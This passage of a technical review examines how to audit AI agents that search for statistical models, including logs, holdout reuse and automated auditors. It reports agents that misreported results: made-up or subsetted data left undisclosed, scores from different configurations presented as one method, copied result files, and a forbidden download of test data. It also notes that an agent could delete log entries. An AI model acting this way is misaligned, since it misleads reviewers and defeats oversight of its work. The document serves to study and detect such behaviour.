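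Subject knowledge can also support assumptions that the agent never tested. For example, the football model keeps each team's attack and defence strengths constant all season. Heuer and Rubner found that the strength of Bundesliga teams changes mainly over the summer break and hardly at all during a season. Their finding is a better reason to accept this assumption than any of the run's scores.

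## Auditing the record of the search

A finished Stan file holds only the winning model. To judge the football model's last edit, a reviewer also needed to know that the agent had tried 12 other models. McLatchie and Vehtari's check for models that won by chance uses the scores of all of them. A reviewer has to get the number of models tried and their scores from the search log.

### What AutoStan's log adds to the final program

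In the main text, Dürr summarizes the long regression run with seven of its 15 models. There, the agent replaces the Student-t likelihood with a mixture at iteration 9 and improves the score by about 0.05. The full log, in an appendix, shows that this gain came from two edits. Adding the mixture gained 0.021, or 4.2 nats over the 200 test points, and fixing its outlier scale at 10 gained another 0.031, or 6.2 nats. So about 60% of the improvement that Dürr attributes to the mixture in the summary came from fixing the scale. Someone who has only the final program can see both edits but can't tell how much each contributed.

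The log also helps a reviewer who wants to replace the 10 with an estimate. The summary mentions only the failed attempt at iteration 10. The model from iteration 8 also estimated the scale and scored much better, though it put the share of outliers at about 10% instead of the true 6%. The published table gives no R-hat for that model, so the reviewer would have to rerun it before building on it.

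Some rejected models did almost as well as the selected one. At iteration 13 of the same run, a model with a "seasonal adjustment" scored 0.0002 worse than the best model, a difference of 0.04 nats over the whole test set. In the football run, a model with separate home effects on attack and defence scored 1.5432, the same as the selected model to four decimal places. The final file contains one version of home advantage, with no record that another version predicted the test matches equally well.

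Subject experts can also use the log to check what the agent considered. A football statistician would probably ask about the Dixon–Coles correction, a standard adjustment for low-scoring matches. The agent tried it at iteration 4 and dropped it because the score worsened by 0.0009. The difference totals less than 0.2 nats over the test matches, which is very little evidence against the correction.

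### What a log has to hold

| What the log should hold | What a reviewer can do with it | What AutoStan keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | Count the candidates and correct for luck | One entry for each scored model |
| The score at each test point | Calculate the standard error of a difference | The average score |
| The data behind each score | Confirm that scores are comparable | One fixed test set per dataset |
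| The reason for each decision | See what the agent expected and how it reacted | The agent's notes |
| The version of the code | Rerun any model and check its score | Snapshots of Stan programs |

AutoStan's agent submits its notes when it starts the evaluation, before it sees the score, so it can't tailor the explanation to the result. This timing also means that each entry explains only why the agent tried a model. A reviewer has to work out from later entries why the agent kept or dropped that model.

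None of the 63 entries in Dürr's tables is a program that failed to compile, so the script probably records only models that produce a score. Omitting the others doesn't distort the count of candidates, because a model without a score can't be selected.

Unlike AutoStan's agent, agents in other systems can change the test data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. The systems had to classify strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. In one experiment, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect method should reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy.

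The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. Luo and colleagues found that it had used a subset of the supplied data or made up new data, which its papers sometimes didn't mention. They found no sign that it had looked at the test labels. Agent Laboratory also used a subset or made-up data in two of its 20 runs, and in one of them it logged that this would speed up training. Neither run's paper disclosed the change. These results would look like breakthroughs in a log that listed scores without the data behind them.

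The record also needs to link each score to the exact code that produced it. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had coding agents try to improve on methods from recent machine learning papers. In one run, Claude Code tested two configurations of a system that matches images with text. The first scored 79.0% at finding the text for an image and 0.1% at finding the image for a text. The second scored 0.1% and 79.26% on the same two tasks. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of a single method. The results table looks normal, but anyone who can trace each score to its configuration will see that neither configuration achieved both.

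*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a much fuller record than AutoStan's. The system works through a research question in rounds, with one hypothesis per round, and splits each round into small tasks. After every task, it saves the agents' conversations, the results so far and the settings. It also commits the code, data and figures to Git, a version control system, with a label for the round and task. A reviewer can therefore open the project as it stood at any step. When there were several hypotheses to choose from, the system keeps the whole list, including those not pursued.

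### Systems that choose by the test score

Dürr states openly in AutoStan's instructions that the test score guides its search. Luo and colleagues had to run an experiment to find this out about the two systems they studied. They had instructed the systems to tune models on validation data and told them that the test labels were withheld, so anyone reading the instructions would assume that the test scores played no part in the choice.

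The researchers ran 20 projects on each system and picked five candidates from each project's log. Within a project, the training, validation and test scores all ranked the candidates in the same order. The researchers then ran the system's own selection step ten times per project to choose a winner. For comparison, they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A selection step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

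| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half the time. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates the results of ordinary projects, where the three scores mostly agree. A careful human might also reject a candidate that does well in validation and badly on the test set, because it looks broken. But they would then have used the test set to choose, and would need new data for an unbiased final score.

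### What automated auditors find

A person can read AutoStan's 15 entries in a few minutes, but larger systems produce far more text. Garikaparthi and colleagues mention logs of more than 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which nobody can check by hand. Several groups have therefore tested whether a language model can do the checking.

Luo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the papers from their two systems and asked whether each contained a particular flaw. They assembled 200 cases for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini judged each case from the paper alone, and again with the paper, the logs and the code.

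| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flawed cases caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

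From the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as guessing. The logs and code helped a great deal, but they helped least with detecting a favourable choice of benchmark and selection by test score. The second flaw matters most for AutoStan. Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed a third of the projects that had it and raised a false alarm on 27% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had this flaw, about four out of five alarms would be false.

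The auditor may be able to do better than this. The printed instructions for detecting selection by test score end with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, which looks like a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, it may have answered the wrong question in some cases.

The study doesn't compare code alone with code plus a log, which would be the most useful comparison for Dürr's claim. Luo and colleagues write that adding the code improves detection further, but the auditor never received the code without the logs, so their results can't show how much a reviewer would learn from the code alone.

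The 80% for data leakage is probably too high as well. The two systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics, so the researchers inserted these flaws by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to put test data into the training set and then edited the logs to match. A real leak may leave much less evidence in the code and logs.

### Good records and scattered records

Queen and colleagues tested how much the organization of a record matters. They had three systems build classifiers for variable stars: their own, a commercial research agent called Kosmos, and a general coding agent that worked in a loop. They took 50 claims from each final report and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then had to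 find the altered claims.

They measured success by F1, which combines the share of the auditor's flags that are correct with the share of altered claims it finds. A perfect auditor scores 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. An auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.67. The low score with the report alone may partly reflect sensible caution, because the auditor could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss.

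The auditor did worse with the records of the other two systems, even though they contained the evidence. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary in Kosmos's record only pointed to another file that held the true value. The researchers also deleted a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion, because the evidence was spread over several experiments and no single entry connected them. A reviewer of an AutoStan model would most want to know about this kind of reuse.

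The high score for DiscoveryAgent shows that the auditor can match claims with records but, as Queen and colleagues point out, not that the records are scientifically sound. In a genetics project with the same system, the agent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, grouping every gene whose name starts with CD. A later audit found this error, which undermined that round's conclusion. A claim that accurately reported the faulty analysis would have passed the matching test.

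### A download traced to its round

Queen and colleagues also used an auditor on a real problem. They had asked DiscoveryAgent to predict how mutations affect proteins and told it not to download test data. During development, the agent used a stored file of predictions. The auditor traced this file through the records to a download of held-out test data and identified the round in which it happened.

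A line of code that loads a stored file looks the same wherever the file came from, so someone reading only the code could easily have missed this. The checkpoints also let the researchers go back to the end of Round 5 . They blocked the relevant websites, restricted the agent's access to files, and continued from Round 6. Further audits found no more access to test data in the later rounds and no leakage in the final model. Kosmos had also fetched labels and scores for this benchmark from the internet, and the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

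These auditors work alongside people as well as alone, and in a small trial they helped human reviewers find more planted errors.

### An inspector for cheating

Garikaparthi and colleagues built their auditor specifically to catch cheating. It reads an agent's logs, its history of code changes and the files it modified. Its instructions would also serve a human reviewer well:

- Find out what the task requires before looking at what the agent did.
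- Trace every reported number to a line in the logs, and confirm that the computation behind it ran to completion.
- Compare the scoring scripts with the originals, and search the code for numbers that match the reported scores.
- Check whether the agent used evaluation data to choose its model.

The inspector, which ran on GPT-5, gave verdicts on 46 runs for about 60 cents each. It passed 15, called 15 suspicious and sent 16 for human review. The researchers checked the 15 suspicious runs by hand and confirmed cheating in all of them, including four test cases where they had planted it.

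It is less clear how much cheating the inspector missed. The researchers report a high false-negative rate. That term normally refers to missed cases, but they attribute the rate to harmless runs that the inspector sent for review. They acknowledge that the inspector may have missed some cheating but do not say how much. The two real cases described in most detail both involved Claude Code. One was the pair of image-matching scores, and in the other the agent copied result files from earlier runs. Yet the inspector called none of the seven Claude Code runs suspicious and sent six of them for review. If those six included the two cheating runs, a human still had to decide whether they were cheating. A suspicious verdict from this inspector is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of that verdict does not rule cheating out.

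### What never reaches the log

All these auditors depend on what the system recorded. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may fail on flaws that leave no trace in the logs, and AutoStan's log has several gaps where such flaws could go unrecorded.

The log records that the agent chose 10 for the outlier scale, but the agent inspected the training data behind that choice in its working session. A reviewer can't tell from the log whether the agent also considered 8 or 12, or what it saw in the data that made 10 look right. A complete transcript of the session, like the conversations DiscoveryAgent saves, would help, but the reasons an agent writes down may not be what led to its choice.

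An auditor also needs to know who can change the log. In AutoStan, the evaluation script writes the scores, which is safer than having the agent report them. But Dürr describes file permissions only for the script and the test data, not for the log. If the agent can edit the log, it could delete an unsuccessful attempt. A reviewer can catch altered scores by rerunning a few of the saved programs, but this won't reveal a missing entry. Keeping a second copy of the log where the agent can't reach it would solve both problems.

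A log also covers only one run. For example, Dürr doesn't publish the scores from the earlier football experiment with unlabelled data. If that experiment used the same test matches, its models belong in the count of candidates. The same goes for any trial runs a researcher makes while adjusting the instructions. A reviewer should therefore ask for the logs of every run on the same data, including those not reported in the paper.

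Finally, the language model's training data may have included the 2024/25 Bundesliga results, since the season ended about ten months before Dürr's paper appeared. No record of the search would show this. The simulated datasets don't have this problem, because Dürr didn't publish the processes that generated them until after the runs.

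## Fresh data and limited feedback as tests of a chosen model

A reviewer can use a good log to estimate how much of a winning score is luck, and fresh data to measure it. The reviewer holds the model fixed, scores it on observations that neither the fitting nor the search has used, and compares the result with the score from the search.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, did this for loops much like AutoStan's. A Qwen language model rewrote its own instructions for a task, such as solving school mathematics problems, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of items that stayed the same in every round. They then scored the final instructions on 600 other items. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when it used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

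A much smaller set of fresh data is enough to remove the bias. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, the estimated gains were right on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### A final set, used once

If the model is fixed before anyone looks at the final test set, its score there is right on average, no matter how many models the agent tried or how it chose among them. This no longer holds once someone uses the result to change the model and tests again on the same data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets a formal condition for agents that update themselves: each candidate must be frozen before a fresh sample is collected to test it.

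Holding out a final set is hard to justify when data are scarce, because the model can't learn from those observations. Dürr suggested two remedies for AutoStan that give up less data, cross-validation and rotating the test set.

### Cross-validation and rotation

Cross-validation divides the data into parts and predicts each part from a model fitted to the others, so every observation is used for both fitting and scoring. In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single observation, but software can usually approximate the results from one fit to all the data instead of refitting the model for each observation. To approximate a fit without a given observation, the software gives less weight to the posterior draws that predicted that observation well.

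Cross-validation gives an almost unbiased score for a single model chosen in advance. But choosing the best of many scores favours lucky models, just as it does with a separate test set. Luck has less effect in cross-validation because more observations are scored.

McLatchie and Vehtari describe a warning sign for searches that add one predictor at a time. With sensible priors, the largest model should predict about as well as any smaller one. If the scores rise to a peak at some intermediate size and then fall, the peak is probably due to selection bias.

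Nested cross-validation removes the bias by repeating the whole search in each round. The analyst holds back one part of the data, runs the search on the rest, scores the chosen model on the part held back, and repeats this for every part. McLatchie and Vehtari call this "often fiendishly expensive". A human analyst can't really do it, because someone who discovered a sine wave in the first round can't forget it in the second, but an agent can start each round with no memory of the previous ones. AutoStan's searches were short, so running five of them would often be practical.

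On a fixed test set, the current model keeps its winning score, including any luck in it, and the next candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and suggest that it may make a loop more conservative. Scoring both models again on a new set removes the old luck, but a bad candidate can still win by chance. They work through an extreme case in which every proposal is slightly harmful. A loop with a fresh set in every round would still accept some proposals, report a gain each time it did, and get steadily worse. They tried redrawing the test set in one setting, with three runs, and it did not raise the final gain.

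### The reusable holdout

The theory of adaptive data analysis deals with analysts who choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use an experiment on pure noise to show how badly this can mislead them. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by a coin flip. No classifier can do better than 50% accuracy on such data.

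The simulated analyst follows a procedure that looks reasonable. It keeps the variables that correlate with the label in the same direction in both the training and holdout sets, takes the 500 strongest, and combines them by vote. The classifier scores over 63% on both sets. Each check reveals only a little about the holdout labels, but the vote combines 500 chance correlations. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap wouldn't help, because the analyst would still use the same data to choose the variables and test the classifier.

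Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, blurred with some random noise), the algorithm returns the training value, which the analyst already knew.
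4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns the holdout value only when a result has failed to generalise. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. On the pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the variables weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. These experiments used looser settings than the proof requires.

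Thresholdout works with averages of quantities between 0 and 1. A companion algorithm, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question about the holdout, so it can handle an unbounded score such as NLPD. To use its guarantee, the analyst has to know how often a fixed model would get the misleading answer by luck. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts the answers to yes or no, for researchers who want to confirm findings before publishing them.

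### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Under the Ladder, a team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best.

A team can easily exploit an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score better than half, and combining them by majority vote. After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ cases, the false advantage grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so even many more submissions make little difference.

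In another version, the margin is set from the data: the new model has to win by more than one standard error of the paired difference, the same quantity that a reviewer computes from the pointwise scores of two Stan programs. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons or for the team's use of earlier answers. They ran it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed.

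They also suggest why reuse often does little harm. An analyst who only checks whether each new model is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. AutoStan's agent doesn't do this because its instructions set no minimum gain. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error would probably have stopped most of the doubtful edits in its runs on grouped data.

### One bit per query

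*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) limits the feedback further. The agent submits a model and learns only whether that model beat the current best. The guarantee comes from counting the possible answers.

Fix the training data and the agent's random choices. What the agent does next then depends only on the answers so far, so each possible string of answers leads to one particular model, whatever the validation data turn out to be. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. If the agent makes at most $T$ queries, the $j$-th improvement can therefore come from at most

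$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

different strings. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a fixed model's average on $n$ points is likely to stray from its true value. Applying it to all $N_j$ models at once gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the share of the total error probability given to the $j$-th improvement.

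With 50 queries, at most 7 improvements, and a total error probability of 5% divided equally, there are about 14 million possible strings by the seventh improvement. The margin only doubles, because the formula depends on the logarithm of that number. The table gives the margins in percentage points of accuracy, alongside the margin for a single model tested once.

| Validation points | One model, tested once | 1st improvement | 4th improvement | 7th improvement |
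|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±1.9 | ±2.4 | ±3.9 | ±4.7 |
| 200 | ±9.6 | ±11.9 | ±19.7 | ±23.5 |

The guarantee is useful with 5,000 data points but too weak to be much use with 200, about the size of AutoStan's larger test sets. Limiting queries to 20, as AutoStan does, would narrow the last margin only to 19.9 points.

The bound also requires a bounded loss, and NLPD is unbounded. A single observation far from the forecast can raise it by any amount, and a very narrow forecast that happens to be right can lower it by any amount. An analyst could cap each observation's score within a range of 6 nats, but the margins at 200 points would then run from 0.7 to 1.4 nats per observation. Only one edit in AutoStan's regression run gained as much as 0.7. The capped score would also no longer be strictly proper.

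One-bit feedback may still be worth having. Bertran and colleagues ran Claude-based agents on eight datasets covering tabular data, images, text and reward models. On all eight, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as those that saw numerical scores, or slightly better. AutoStan's script could likewise print only "better" or "not better". It could still show the sampler diagnostics in full, because a correctly written program's diagnostics depend only on the training data. One-bit feedback would also slow the leak through `log_lik`, from one number about the test outcomes per run to one bit.

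Two other methods decide which changes a self-improving agent may keep. *PACE* (2026) uses a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and, for each item that only one of the two versions gets right, bets half its current money on the new version. To limit the error rate to 5%, it accepts the new version only when the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins. The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so false acceptances can still accumulate over a long run. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) instead divides one error budget among all possible histories of decisions, so the limit covers the whole run even though the test set is reused.

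In Hu and Tang's experiments, none of the stricter rules they tested over whole runs beat keeping whatever scored better. They also note that PACE's guarantee no longer holds if you choose the best of several candidates before the test or reuse items between rounds.

### Passing on only a short description

Bertran and colleagues also tried the reverse restriction, limiting the information that leaves the search. One agent searched for up to several hundred iterations using numerical validation scores. Each time it found a new best model, a second agent read the record and summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent built a model from the summary and the training data, without access to the validation data, code or log. For a movie-review classifier, the summary named a standard pretrained model and a few training settings.

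When a new agent rebuilt 41 models from 32-token summaries, 38 came within 5% of the original's validation score or beat it. The three failures were on image datasets. When the researchers left the summary blank on six datasets, the new agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the short descriptions contained most of what the search had found.

If a good strategy fits into a short message, that is evidence that it generalises. A 10-bit message can pick out at most 1,024 models. If it is unlikely that any of them would score far above its true level by luck, then it is also unlikely for the one the message selects. Memorising the labels of 200 coin flips takes 200 bits, so they can't fit in such a message. The receiving agent's general knowledge doesn't count against the limit, as long as it contains nothing about the validation data.

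The numerical guarantee for the prompts is weak, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 32-token message allows an error of 19 percentage points at $n = 5{,}000$ and 95 points at $n = 200$. The guarantee treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although almost none describe a sensible strategy.

To test whether the method catches overfitting, the researchers then deliberately caused overfitting. They gave the agents full access to the validation data and told them their only objective was to maximize the validation score. On some datasets they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never seen. The researchers counted a rebuilt model as a failure if its validation score was more than 5% worse than the original's. With 128-token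 summaries, all 38 of these overfitted results failed, as did 6 of the other 64, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

These agents were training directly on the validation data, so this was a test of gross overfitting. AutoStan's doubtful gains are far smaller. On the larger grouped dataset, 5% of the final NLPD is 14 nats over the test set, while the whole search gained less than half a nat. A percentage of NLPD is also a poor threshold because the score can be zero or negative and changes with the units of the data.

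### Short code or readable code

These results favour simple strategies, whether or not they produce something readable. They therefore don't support Dürr's claim, even though a Stan program is a short and readable description of a model. The counting argument depends only on length. One of the successful summaries begins "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn nobias", which few people can read, and it describes a neural network whose weights nobody can interpret. The Codex programs in the Quran study were readable code, yet some of them contained memorised answers.

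Readability helps indirectly, because a reviewer can see roughly how long a description of the program would be. A list of unexplained constants is a warning because it takes longer to describe than a sine wave and a straight line, which need only a few words.

Even a very short description of a model can preserve a little of the luck in its score. "Use a Student-t likelihood and give each group its own noise level" fully describes two edits that have no basis in the process that generated AutoStan's grouped data. A fresh agent given that sentence and the training data would write almost the same model and get almost the same score on the same test set, including the part due to luck. Bertran and colleagues judged their rebuilt models on the original validation data, so these edits would pass their test too. Choosing one of 16 models takes only four bits, which limits how much luck the choice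 can contain, but the gains from these edits are small enough to fall within that limit.

### Noise in the evaluation

Some apparent overfitting comes from unreliable evaluation. Earlier research agents did worse on Kaggle tasks the longer they searched, and their developers blamed overfitting to the validation data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected the evaluation instead, because those agents had split the data themselves and reported their own scores. A mediocre model could score best because its split was easy, and a bug could produce a perfect score that misled the rest of the search.

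The researchers reproduced the problem, then changed the evaluation. They divided the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final model. They hid the labels of both smaller sets from the agent and computed the scores outside its environment. The table shows the agent's average position among the human competitors, where 100 is first place.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
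|---|---|---|
| Agents split the data and report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden sets and outside scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the final model by its search scores worked almost as well as choosing it by its scores on the unseen 10%. If the agents had been fitting chance patterns in the search set, choosing with the unseen data should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused most of the earlier decline, but warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more computing time. Because they changed several things at once, their results don't show how much each change helped.

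Their finding is reassuring for AutoStan, which uses a fixed test set and scores the models outside the agent's control. When every model is scored on the same test points, an easy split helps them all equally. But a fixed set doesn't protect against models that happen to fit those particular points, a risk that depends heavily on the number of points.

### When adaptation matters

The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had at least 5,000 cases, and in ordinary searches the validation and held-out scores stayed close. With that much data and a few dozen queries, adaptation to the validation set is a minor concern. Suppose one model scores better by an average of 0.01 nats per observation, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across observations. Over 5,000 observations, its expected total advantage is 50 nats, with a standard error of 14. Over 200, it is 2 nats with a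 standard error of 2.8, so the worse model will often score higher by chance.

*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes an example of the more worrying case. An automated system tuned a classifier of safe and unsafe videos by trying about 5,000 configurations on the same 592 videos. Errors fell from 28 under the original hand-written rules to 12. In the last step that raised the score, the system caught one more unsafe video but also raised two more false alarms, which improved its balanced accuracy from 0.9849 to 0.9851. A search that chooses between models on differences this small is responding to individual videos.

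Kim and Park report that the score held up when they left out one type of video at a time, and they give a bootstrap interval of 0.977 to 0.994. Neither check corrects for the selection, because the system had already used all 592 videos to choose the configuration. Much of the improvement may be real, but only new videos could show how much. Kim and Park warn of this risk and advise keeping a separate test set for the final report.

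AutoStan's small test sets are much closer to this case than to the benchmarks with thousands of points, although it tries far fewer models.

### A protocol for 300 observations

Suppose a reviewer has 300 independent observations and wants an agent to build a Stan model.

1. **Set aside 60 observations at random before the search starts.** Neither the agent nor its evaluation script should be able to open the file. If the model is meant to predict new groups or later dates, whole groups or the latest dates should go into this set instead.
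2. **Write down the final comparison.** It should name a simple baseline model, the score, and the smallest gain that would matter in practice.
3. **Run the search on the other 240 with ten-fold cross-validation.** The folds stay the same for every model. The agent may try 20 models, and keeps a change only if the total gain exceeds its standard error. The log stores the score at every observation.
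4. **Finish the review before opening the final set.** The reviewer reads the program, tests it on simulated data, removes components without good support and replaces any priors that came from the data. Then the program and the baseline are frozen.
5. **Fit both models to the 240 observations and score them once on the 60.** The report gives the difference and its standard error, whatever they turn out to be.

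Cross-validation in step 3 lets the agent read all 240 observations, so the one-bit bound doesn't apply and hiding the scores would achieve little. The alternative is to hide, say, 80 of them as a validation set, but then each comparison would use only a third as many points. With so few observations, it seems better to search with the less noisy cross-validation score and rely on the final set for an unbiased result.

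For example, suppose the search reports a gain of 24 nats over the baseline, or 0.10 per observation, and the pointwise differences between the two models have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If none of the gain is luck, the expected gain on a final set of 60 observations is about 6 nats, with a standard error of 3.9. A result of 6 would be consistent with the search but only 1.5 standard errors above zero. A result of −2 would be about two standard errors below the expected 6, which would suggest that much of the reported gain was luck. Sixty observations are therefore too few to confirm a gain this modest, although they could confirm a large one.

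If that isn't enough, the reviewer can turn the protocol into nested cross-validation, provided that step 4 follows rules written in advance. The agent runs five separate searches, each leaving out a different 60 observations and starting without the earlier logs. Each of the 300 observations then serves as fresh data once. The expected gain becomes 30 nats, roughly 3.5 times its standard error of about 8.7. This standard error is approximate because the five searches share most of their data. Since each search may end with a different model, the result also measures how well the agent's method works on this dataset. A sixth search on all 300 observations produces the model for use.

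If the gain doesn't hold up, the reviewer can keep the baseline, or use the new model and report the gain as unconfirmed. The agent can also search again with the 60 observations included, but another test would need new observations, such as next season's matches for the football model.

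## How many errors human reviewers find

Step 4 of the protocol leaves the whole review of the program to one person, and Dürr's claim relies on the same kind of reader. Both depend on people reading the code an AI gives them and finding its errors.

Many researchers seem to skip reading the code that AI writes for them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a survey in the summer of 2025. Each respondent described one recent programming task and how they decided that the AI's output was acceptable. An account could mention several checks.

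| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Asked another AI | 0.4% |

Only one in five of the respondents' accounts mentions reading the code, which is the check Dürr's argument depends on. The most common check was running the code, which reveals little about a Stan program because even an empty one runs. The true share who read the code is probably higher, because O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the respondent mentioned it. Most respondents used ChatGPT, and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool, so these results may not describe how people who supervise agents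 work.

Respondents also rated their confidence in their evaluation of the output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between these ratings and the checks respondents described. The ratings were instead related to people's confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. A reviewer's assurance that a program is sound is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked it thoroughly.

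### One hour with the paper and the code

Queen and colleagues measured how many errors people find when that is their only job. An AI wrote up five rounds of DiscoveryAgent's work on protein mutations as an academic paper. Language models then proposed 75 changes that would make the paper contradict the code or the logs. The researchers dropped the easiest ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in an hour, and planted the remaining 36 in the paper.

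Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper as they would for a conference. The study randomly assigned four of them to review it with access to the code and keyword search, but no AI. The other four also had the full research record and an audit agent that could answer questions about it.

| | Paper and code | Also the research record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
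| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Four people who each worked for an hour without AI found one planted error between them. The audit agent helped a great deal, but people who had it still missed about 90% of the planted errors. The researchers counted only findings that matched a planted error. The other findings weren't necessarily wrong, since an AI-written paper may well contain other errors.

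The size of the difference is very uncertain with four people per group. Even if everyone with the audit agent did better than everyone without it, random assignment alone would produce a separation that complete, in one direction or the other, about once in 35 tries. The groups also differed in two ways, because only one had the AI and the record. Some planted errors may have been detectable only by checking the logs, which the other group never saw.

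More importantly for AutoStan, a reviewer could confirm every planted error by finding the right line in the files, so the study mostly tests how fast people can search. AutoStan's programs are short enough to read in full, and its doubtful edits don't contradict anything. The Student-t likelihood did improve the score on the grouped data, and the program, the log and the agent's report are all consistent with that. A reviewer has to judge whether the improvement would last.

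### Seventy-two time-series projects

The best evidence on errors that nobody planted comes from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) examines 72 final projects from the course. Each project fitted a model in which a hidden state, such as the number of people infected, changes step by step and is measured with noise. About five students reviewed each project, with access to both the report and the source code. The instructor evaluated their reviews, added comments and published a combined list of problems. If an error was not on that list, about six people had usually missed it.

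Lee and colleagues then had four AI agents review the same projects, all using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the combination that wrote AutoStan's models. One agent had no special instructions. The other three had a checklist for this kind of analysis, and one of them also wrote new instructions for itself as it went along. Each agent could run the code and raise up to 15 points.

The agents found 32% to 36% of the problems on the human lists, and checklists made no clear difference to this share. Most of the points the agents raised were not on the human lists. For the agent without a checklist, this was true of five points in six, including about six per project that it labelled major.

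Human reviewers disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another human had raised about the same paper, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. Part of that disagreement is about taste, but if a second expert repeats only a quarter of the first one's points, a single review is unlikely to be complete.

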